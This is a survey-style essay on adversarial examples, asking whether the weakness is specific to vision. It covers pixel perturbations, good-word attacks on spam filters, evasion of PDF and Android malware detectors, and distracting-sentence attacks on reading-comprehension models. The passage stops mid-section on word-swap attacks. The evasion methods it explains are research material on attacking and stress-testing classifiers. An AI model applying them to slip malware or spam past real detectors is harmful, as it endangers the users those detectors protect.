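# Adversarial attacks beyond image recognition, and whether the weakness is specific to vision

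## What adversarial examples are, and three ways the problem could be confined to vision

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning system fail at a task it does well on ordinary inputs, in a case where a person would not fail. The best-known ones are photographs. An attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and a program that labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for many other systems, including speech recognizers, text models and programs that play games. They disagree about what these attacks have in common. Some think machine vision has a peculiar defect that is largely unrelated to failures elsewhere. Others think the image results exposed a gap between what training produces and what designers want, and that this gap exists in learned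 systems generally.

### The discovery in image classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its designers choose a formula with many adjustable values, called weights, and a training procedure tunes the weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. By 2013 the most accurate classifiers were deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of such formulas. Most of these were convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture, so they respond to the same local pattern wherever it appears.

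Training holds the pictures fixed and works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead held the weights fixed and used a numerical optimizer to search for a very small change to the picture that would produce a wrong label. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals to the eye, but AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, labelled the altered ones "ostrich". The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", but Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier in 2013, and traces the first written record to an e-mail of 2012. Spammers had already been evading learned filters for years.

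Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled another with a different design, or one trained on a separate part of the data. Their procedure also worked on handwritten-digit classifiers without convolution, including a linear one. Although their paper made the problem famous as one of image networks, these results were some evidence that the network design was not the cause.

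A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Write x for the picture, y for its true label, θ for the weights and J for the error that training tries to reduce. The change to the picture is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the error rises as the pixel's value increases. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. With an ε of 0.007 (about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record), the method made GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, classify an image of a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* gives the network's confidence as 60% for "panda" before the change and 99% for "gibbon" after.

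One step was enough to fool quite different models. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the method used an ε of 0.25 and raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9%. It raised that of a deep maxout network to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A shift of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A convolutional maxout network, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 set, reached an error rate of 87.15% at an ε of 0.1.

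### What an attacker knows and may change

How much an attack proves depends on its threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by these criteria, as well as by the type of data and the stage of learning at which they occur. Adversarial examples are used after training, when the attacker chooses the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one.

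For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by a single number, the perturbation size. The most common measure is the max norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. A threat model with the limit ε lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. A limit on the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change. A classifier's average-case error is its error rate on ordinary pictures. Its worst-case error is its error rate when an attacker picks the most damaging change to each picture that the limit permits.

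These definitions make the mathematics tractable but leave a good deal out. In *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture from a 2021 Berkeley course, Levine warns, "Real attackers don't care about your definitions". One of the lecture's examples is a road sign physically altered so that an unedited photograph of it fools the classifier. The limit ε is also only a stand-in for the judgment that a person would not be misled. It is a fairly good one for pictures, but text and board games have no equally natural number, because swapping a word or placing a stone elsewhere is a discrete change rather than a small shift in some quantity. In those domains, somebody has to judge each case and decide whether a competent person would have failed too.

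*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines three levels of attacker access, roughly as follows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A gray-box attacker can run the model on any input but cannot see its internals. This attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Levine points out that the fast method needs only the gradient's sign, and that a moderate number of queries is enough. A black-box attacker has little or no access to the target, though many writers, including Levine, use the term more broadly to include gray-box attacks.

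A black-box attacker is left with transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another. The attacker trains their own model for the same task, builds adversarial examples against it and sends them to the target. Transfer also helps diagnose the weakness, because accidents of a single training run cannot explain why separately trained systems fail on the same input. But Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, devised a way to build adversarial examples that do not transfer between models, so at least some exploit the accidents of one classifier.

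### The linear argument

Early explanations blamed the extreme complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for nearly the opposite cause, and their argument starts from the simplest learned model in common use. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Logistic regression then turns the score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 3 gives 0.95.

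Suppose that an attacker may move each input by at most ε and wants the score as high as possible. Each input contributes to the sum separately, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time, adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The whole change is η = ε·sign(w), and the score rises by

w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of inputs. No other change within the limit does more damage.

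In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), Andrej Karpathy gives an example with ten inputs, where every weight is 1 or −1. The original score is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the right direction adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, which raises it to 2 and the probability to 88%. A shift of 0.5 is noticeable when the inputs range from −4 to 5. Much smaller changes can have the same effect when there are more inputs. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each pixel moves by ε = 0.05 in the right direction, the score again rises by 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5. A picture that started with a score of −2 and a probability of 12% ends with a score of 3 and a probability of 95%. The average weight is a hundred times smaller than in Karpathy's example and each change is ten times smaller, but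 having a thousand times as many inputs makes up for both.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of roughly equal size the score would typically move by about εm√n, here 0.05, which is a hundredth of the aligned change's effect. This is why a classifier can classify grainy photographs correctly and still be fooled by a change that looks fainter than the grain, and why training on noisy pictures gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the training pictures of their maxout network, its error rate on adversarial examples stayed between 86% and 91%.

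Deep networks are not linear overall, but they are built from nearly linear components, which make training easier, so over short distances the gradient plays the role that the weights play in the linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by tracing the scores along the adversarial direction for one picture of a digit. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer held over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples were rare pockets in an otherwise sound classifier. The same account explains transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights roughly lines up with another's. When a deep maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer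 84.6% of the time.

The argument has limits, which its proponents partly acknowledged. It does not explain every error or every case of transfer in their own experiments, or why the weights point where they do. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) takes up this last question and describes an experiment in which researchers alter each training picture imperceptibly until an existing classifier assigns it a wrong class, then relabel the picture with that class. To a person, every label in the new set is a mistake, yet a new classifier trained only on this set does well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The imperceptible changes must therefore carry patterns that help to predict the class in natural photographs, even though people do not see them. On this account, a classifier may be fragile partly because it has learned its task well, using patterns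 its designers did not have in mind.

The n inputs in the derivation need not be pixels. They could be samples of a sound wave or readings from a robot's joints. But the derivation does assume that there are many inputs, that the attacker can change them all by small continuous amounts, and that the weights do not shrink as fast as the number of inputs grows. These are substantial assumptions, and pictures satisfy them unusually well.

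### The narrow reading and who held it

The narrow reading treats adversarial vulnerability as a defect of machine perception, above all vision, that reveals little about AI systems in general. It is hard to find anyone who defended this view at length in print. It appears mostly in the work of writers who attribute it to others and then correct it. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that people had often taken the results for a flaw of deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Karpathy spoke of confusion among laymen, and Goodfellow listed myths without saying whose they were. Such reports show that the view was in circulation, but not how many specialists held it. The view also combines several claims that attribute the vulnerability to different causes and would be refuted by different evidence.

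The input version of the claim says that images are exceptional because they consist of many continuous pixels, all of which can shift imperceptibly at once. Karpathy denied this when he wrote that the results are "not specific to images, ConvNets" (convolutional networks), and he attributed the prominence of images to pictures being fun to look at. He named speech recognition as another field where the flaw exists, but his own experiments all used pictures. The linear argument gives the input version its best support, since it shows how much the attack depends on the inputs being numerous and continuous. Attacks on speech recognizers would weaken the claim only slightly, because a recording is also a long series of continuous values that an attacker can shift by tiny amounts. A defender of the claim could widen "images" to "dense signals" and concede little. An attack on a game-playing program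 that takes the screen as its input would not weaken the claim at all, because the input is still an image. Attacks on text are a better test, because an attacker cannot shift a word by 0.007. An attacker who can only make legal moves in a shared game, and cannot edit the victim's input, would be a better test still. A defender might reply that such failures are ordinary mistakes with a different cause, and the reply has some force wherever a person could have made the same mistake.

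The architecture version attributes the weakness to networks designed for images, above all convolutional ones. A looser form attributes it to deep learning as a whole. Lipton opposed that form in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, calling many of the problems "ubiquitous in most machine learning contexts". A more specific form appeared in the discussion under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples and AI safety. A commenter said that one symptom, classifiers' excessive reliance on fine texture over shape, "seems specific to convnets" and fades in large vision transformers, a newer type of network. A further reply in the thread granted that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" for the newer models and only look less strange to people.

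Evidence from vision had already weakened this version. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which has no layers, to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of adversarial ones. Karpathy fooled a linear ImageNet classifier by adding a fraction of its weights for "goldfish" to an unrelated picture, though the classifier was right only about 3% of the time to begin with. Engstrom and colleagues report that standard network designs become robust when they train on a suitably altered set of pictures, so the design cannot be the whole cause. They add that design may still matter, since only certain designs may be able to learn the fragile patterns. Outside vision, the architecture version can explain any attack on a system that contains convolutional layers, as programs that play Atari games or Go commonly do. Successful attacks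 on systems without them, such as a linear spam filter, would count against it. Only attacks on models that are not neural networks can test the looser form, which blames deep learning.

The capability version attributes the problem to the immaturity of current systems and expects it to disappear in systems at or above human level. This view had a real following, though the evidence for that is again mainly second-hand. Engstrom and colleagues recall that researchers regarded fragility as a shortcoming of current models and often expected progress towards "better" or "bug-free" models to remove it. In an essay, FAR.AI attributes much the same assumption to the AI safety community and asks whether adversarial examples are "merely an artifact of the ML systems being insufficiently capable". FAR.AI doubts this but takes the idea seriously, noting that greater capability often improves robustness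 and that incompetence is one of the main reasons present systems are vulnerable.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a similar but more careful view in a 2018 reply quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger model than classifying most pictures correctly, but that "if you had enough capacity+data then adversarial training would probably be robust". Adversarial training means adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. On this view, robustness is attainable, but an accurate model is not automatically robust. The early results fit that reasonably well. Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, a large gain, but its error rate on ordinary digits was under 1%. A later experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which the essay recounts,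 is more encouraging. They trained image classifiers against small perturbations and then attacked them with larger ones. The changes that fooled these classifiers also altered what human subjects reported seeing, so the classifiers' remaining errors had become more like human errors.

Better accuracy on ordinary pictures has not been enough by itself to make classifiers robust. According to FAR.AI, the best classifiers in early 2023 labelled 91.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but the best method with a mathematical guarantee could ensure correct labels for only 54.6% when an attacker could make small, invisible changes. That is below the 62% AlexNet reached on unaltered pictures in 2012. A defender of the capability version can attribute all this to immature systems, and can say the same about attacks on weak text models, speech recognizers or simulated robots. It is harder to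 explain in this way FAR.AI's report that the Go program KataGo, which plays far above human level, lost to a weak opponent. The defender could still argue that superhuman skill in one narrow game is the wrong kind of capability, and that robustness will come with generality.

### The broad reading

On the broad reading, adversarial examples are a sign of a general gap between what training rewards and what designers intend, which a determined search can find in any learned system. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this view in a 2014 paper that experimented only on images. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but proves fake elsewhere, and suggested that good test results do not show that a model has learned the concepts behind the labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea to future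 systems in the 2018 exchange with Christiano. He expected training by gradient descent to keep producing the "weird squiggles in the learned function that adversarial examples expose in current nets", even in systems that think as well as people do. Researchers at FAR.AI guess, as an empirical matter, that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every contemporary system that solves a non-trivial task.

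The qualification "non-trivial" is necessary because some simple learned models don't have the flaw. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function network, a model that responds strongly only to inputs near examples it has seen. It was wrong on 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, which was at least a sign that the input was unfamiliar. They could not get deeper networks of this kind to fit even their training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to attack, but this applies to the methods then in use and doesn't rule out better ones. Researchers at FAR.AI also think a solution is possible, and put the chance that nobody ever finds one at 35%.

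The broad reading is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a failed attack to a short search or a weak attacker. Successful attacks in many fields support it only to the extent that they have more in common than the fact that a system failed. A spam filter that misses a misspelled word and a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon may both have learned a shortcut instead of the intended concept, or they may merely both be imperfect. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at how much the attacker had to know and change, whether the attack transfers, and whether the system was otherwise good enough at its task for the failure to be surprising.

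## Spam filters and malware detectors: attacks that came before image classifiers

Spammers were getting past learned classifiers about ten years before anyone fooled a deep network with an altered photograph. The first statistical spam filters learned from examples which words were typical of spam. They worked well until spammers began breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and padding their messages with harmless ones. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers switched to others.

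### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains from each correct verdict and loses from each mistake, most of all when it blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses something for every change made to it. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the message under the filter's threshold with the smallest total loss, and to leave the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain from delivery.

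They tried this against naive Bayes, the standard method for spam filters at the time, on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each delivered message and lost 1 point for each word added, so it was worth adding up to about 20 words. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

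Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it calculates which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as that exact message, and it counts their probability as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. The result depends on the generous assumption that the spammer knows the original filter's weights but doesn't suspect that the filter has changed. When the researchers ran the game for more rounds, the two sides never settled. Words the spammer had overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them, and they then began to count as signs of legitimate mail again.

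### Good words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called these assumptions unrealistic and studied spammers who do not know the weights. In a good word attack, the spammer keeps the original message and adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. A naive Bayes filter gives each word the weight

w = ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)),

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Take an invented filter that treats spam and legitimate mail as equally common and blocks any message with more than a 90% probability of being spam, which corresponds to a total above 2.20.

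| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 10% | 1% | +2.30 |
| offer | 20% | 4% | +1.61 |
| click | 30% | 10% | +1.10 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | −1.39 |

A message with the first three words has a total of 5.01 and a spam probability of 99.3%, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "attached", the total falls to 2.01 and the probability to 88%, and the message gets through with its advertisement intact. Adding five words with scores as low as that of "meeting", instead of these two, would bring the probability below 5%.

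This is the same sum as in the linear argument, with words in place of pixels. But a spammer can only add whole words, so they choose the few with the most helpful weights from a very large vocabulary.

Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which here amounts to logistic regression on the words. They counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. A spammer with no access to the filter did worse by adding random dictionary words, because so much spam already contained random words, and much better by adding words that were frequent in news articles or Usenet posts but rare in spam. With the best lists of such words, the spammer had to add 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

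A spammer who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed far fewer words. The spammer started with a legitimate message and changed it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocked it. Any word that got this barely blocked message through when added had to be a good one. With a few thousand test messages, the spammer could find enough good words that adding 59 was sufficient against naive Bayes and adding 20 was sufficient against maximum entropy. A longer search, with more than 60,000 test messages, reduced these numbers to 29 and 9.

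The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But it was easier to beat with test messages because it had put very large weights on some words. Limiting the weights during training forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. In this pair, at least, the more accurate filter was more vulnerable, which goes against the simplest form of the capability version of the narrow reading.

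Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective against the attack. Their best word lists had made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test reused word lists built against the old filters, and a real spammer could search for new words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding those words.

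### Malicious documents and programs

In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended these attacks beyond simple weighted sums in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, which carry code that attacks the reader's computer. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file and computed a score g(x) from the counts x, where a positive score meant "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the counts that

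minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰.

The first condition limits the number of added keywords. The second lets the attacker add keywords but never remove any, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy. The attacker uses gradient descent to lower g, much as later attackers on image networks would.

The researchers trained and tested the detectors on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set them to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless ones. A linear support vector machine, another classifier that computes a weighted sum, almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. A version with a curved boundary took more keywords to fool. Small neural networks seemed much more robust, but part of this advantage came from a limitation of the attack. The networks' score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attacker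 no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the file towards the keyword counts of known harmless files, the search succeeded much more often. Attackers who didn't have the detector's weights could train a substitute model on 100 files that the real detector had labelled, and the resulting attacks were only slightly less successful.

In the same year, according to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), Šrndić and Laskov found that their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDFs against a curved-boundary detector. They wrongly credited the detector's nonlinearity, but their strategy was suited to linear detectors. When they later used the gradient attack, they showed that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

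In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted an attack from the image literature to detectors of malicious Android apps. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of about 129,000 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. The input is a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests access to the camera. They used networks without convolution because such a list has no spatial pattern.

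The attacker has the network's weights and computes which absent feature would most raise the "harmless" score if added. The attacker adds that feature, recomputes the gradient and repeats, up to 20 times. To keep the app working, Grosse and colleagues allowed only additions to its manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions. Adding a feature there takes one line and doesn't change the code. Their preferred network was about 98% accurate on ordinary apps, but the attack fooled it on roughly 64% of the malware it had previously caught, with about 14 additions on average. The attack succeeded 60% to 80% of the time against most of the other networks, compared with up to 97% for a similar attack on images of digits. Reducing the number of features generally made the networks easier to fool. Retraining on disguised malware helped most of them.

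These rates are hard to translate into practical risk. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to a few changes in the features a detector uses, when they can rewrite or encrypt their code. A real attacker has more freedom than the one in Grosse and colleagues' experiment, but usually knows less about the detector.

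Recent attacks change the program itself. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes a system that learns by trial and error which modifications to make to a working Android app, without seeing the detector's internals. Its success rate was 20.9% to 39.2% higher than those of earlier Android attacks. Results against commercial products have been mixed. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that an attack by Kozák and colleagues evaded one research classifier 53.84% of the time, but leading antivirus engines only 2.31% of the time on average. An earlier attack, MERLIN, had evaded one commercial antivirus 70% of the time.

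Defences have improved as well, from a low base. *DeepTrust* (2025) presents a detector from a 2025 competition in robust Android malware detection. When attackers manipulated the features, it outscored rival methods by up to 266% in relative terms, and it raised false alarms on under 1% of harmless apps. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the rival in that comparison scored 27% at most. Some analysts now use large language models to examine suspicious files, which has brought back something close to the good word attack. *ALIBI* (2026) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 against malware in which attackers have planted signs of legitimacy.

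### Whether vision researchers discovered the problem

Biggio and Roli argue that the field began in 2004, ten years before the work on image networks where the usual history starts. They describe the spam studies as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. By 2010, on their account, researchers knew that linear classifiers were vulnerable and had tried defences such as spreading the weight evenly over many words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. People working on deep networks later reinvented several known techniques, including attacks through a substitute model. Biggio has a stake in this history as first author of the 2013 paper, but the publication dates support their account, as Goodfellow acknowledges.

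The vision researchers did find something new, as Biggio and Roli explain. Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors, so they looked for changes that would make a classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that altered a label. They expected it to visibly affect the object or its background, and were surprised that they could hardly see it.

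A defender of the usual history can reply that this surprise is what matters. Everyone knew that someone free to choose the words could beat a filter that counts them, and nobody had thought that such a filter understood the mail. It was more surprising that an image network could be right about most photographs and then confidently mislabel an altered one that looked unchanged. Goodfellow similarly explains that the earlier work attracted little interest because, until about 2013, mistakes by learned systems "were the rule, not the exception". Dalvi and colleagues' filter, for example, was already missing a fifth of the spam before anyone attacked it.

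The reply explains why the image results became famous, but it does not show that attacks on images are different in kind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. A padded spam message still reads as spam, and a malicious app does the same harm with 14 more lines in its manifest, so a competent judge would classify both as before. The worked example shows that high confidence is not specific to images either. Biggio and colleagues used the same algorithm on both kinds of target, making a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7" before turning to PDFs.

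This evidence counts heavily against two versions of the narrow reading. The input version cannot explain attacks that added whole words, keywords and yes-or-no features, though the weaker claim that an attacker needs many inputs to choose from still holds. The evidence against the architecture version is stronger, since none of the filters and detectors in the studies from 2004 to 2016 used convolution and several were not neural networks. The evidence tests the capability version only weakly, because these systems were much less capable than a person who recognizes spam at a glance.

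The support for the broad reading is also modest. Gilmer and colleagues point out that attackers can fool hand-written rules and human inspectors too, so a successful evasion does not by itself show a fault in learning. The designers of word-counting filters also knew from the start that the words were only clues to spam, so these filters are poor evidence about systems that seem to have learned the intended concept.

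## Text models: distracting sentences and swapped words

Early spam filters only counted words. By 2017, neural networks could answer questions about encyclopedia articles almost as accurately as people, which made it easier to believe they had learned to read. Attacks on these models are a better test of whether the weakness is specific to vision than attacks on spam filters. They are harder to build than attacks on pictures. They are also harder to judge, because researchers often disagree about whether an altered text still means the same thing.

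### Why the image recipe does not carry over

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly and relies on people not noticing, but neither part works for text. A text model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to those numbers would raise the error most. But the changed numbers usually fall between the embeddings of real words, so they don't match any word the attacker could type. The attacker could replace each changed embedding with the nearest real word, but Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that this would change words throughout the sentence without regard for how they fit together, and readers would find the result odd.

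Readers can see every change to a text, and one word can reverse its meaning. If an attacker changes "good movie" to "bad movie" and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative, the new label is correct. People can check a few hundred altered texts for such changes in meaning, but an attack may try thousands of candidates for a single input, so attackers mostly rely on an automatic proxy. They usually use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, so antonyms, which appear in similar contexts, can have similar embeddings. Attackers therefore prefer embeddings that researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

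*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four things an attacker may need to preserve: the meaning, the grammar, most of the characters, and the appearance of an untampered text. It illustrates these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" leaves good English with the wrong meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" has roughly the right meaning, but no reader would take it for Shakespeare. Which of the four matter depends on what the attacker wants. Even a perfect synonym can change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that involves telling modern English from early modern English.

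### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided the problem of paraphrase by leaving the original text unchanged and adding a sentence to the end. The new sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so the correct answer stays the same.

The experiments used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph. The usual measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The best system at the time scored 84.7 out of 100, and people scored 91.2.

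The main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. It first alters the question so that the real answer no longer fits, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" Next, it picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. Up to five versions remain, and the attacker tries each on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

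One of the paragraphs stated that the quarterback John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A system correctly named Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about the jersey number that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

They tried AddSent on sixteen published models, twelve of which they had not used while developing it. They also tested two variants. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so the attacker needs no access to the model. AddAny doesn't require grammatical sentences, and its results are gibberish. It starts with ten random common words and keeps swapping them for other common words, or for words from the question, whenever this makes the model's expected answer worse. The table gives average F1 scores.

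| Added text | Four main models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the substantial drop in people's scores under AddSent comes from the way the attack works. It keeps the worst result from up to five tries, so people's chance mistakes are more likely to count. With AddOneSent, which gives them only one try, their score fell by just 3.4 points. When the four main models went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer.

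The models seem to have been matching words. One of them, an ensemble version of a network called BiDAF, held up better when the paragraph repeated part of the question exactly. The paragraph contained four consecutive words of the question in 41.5% of the cases where the model withstood the attack, but in only 21.0% of the cases where it failed. This supports the broad reading more than the spam results did. The designers wanted a system that finds the statement that answers the question, but training rewarded it for finding the right words in ordinary paragraphs, where a sentence that looks like the question usually does answer it. A model that had learned only to look for that resemblance could therefore score well until somebody added a second sentence that looked like the question.

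The sentences from AddSent transferred well between models. Those chosen against one of the four main models lowered the others' scores to between 31.6 and 40.3. The gibberish from AddAny transferred much less well, mostly leaving the other models' scores at 45 to 61. So the grammatical sentences exploited a weakness that the models shared, while the gibberish depended more on the peculiarities of one network.

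Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. When Jia and Liang trained a BiDAF model on paragraphs with added sentences, its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Later benchmarks tried to remove such loopholes. According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), AddSent-Diverse varied the added sentences more, and SQuAD 2.0 mixed in questions that the paragraph does not answer.

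### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang called the reading models overstable because the models didn't respond to differences that mattered. Asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880, such a model may treat a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it were about Tesla. An image classifier that changes its label after an invisible change to a picture has the opposite problem, oversensitivity.

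Later work showed that image models can also miss differences between inputs, which makes it hard to argue that image and text models fail for unrelated reasons. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) presents a set of different pictures for which a competitive ImageNet network gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The paper attributes this to the classifier relying on a few highly predictive features and ignoring everything else. That description would also fit a reading model that matches words.

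Training a model to be less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers others had trained to withstand small perturbations, including some with a mathematical guarantee. They made small changes that led human labellers to assign a different class, but the classifiers kept their original answer, as the guarantee required for those that had one. Keeping a perturbation within the size limit therefore did not ensure that people would still see the same class. Text models can also be oversensitive, as attacks that swap characters and words show.

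### Swapping characters and words

These attacks all search for a text x′ close to the original text x that changes the model's answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the conditions as

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε,

where F is the classifier and Sim is an automatic measure of similarity. For images, ε is the most that the attacker may change. Here it is the least similarity that the attacker must keep.

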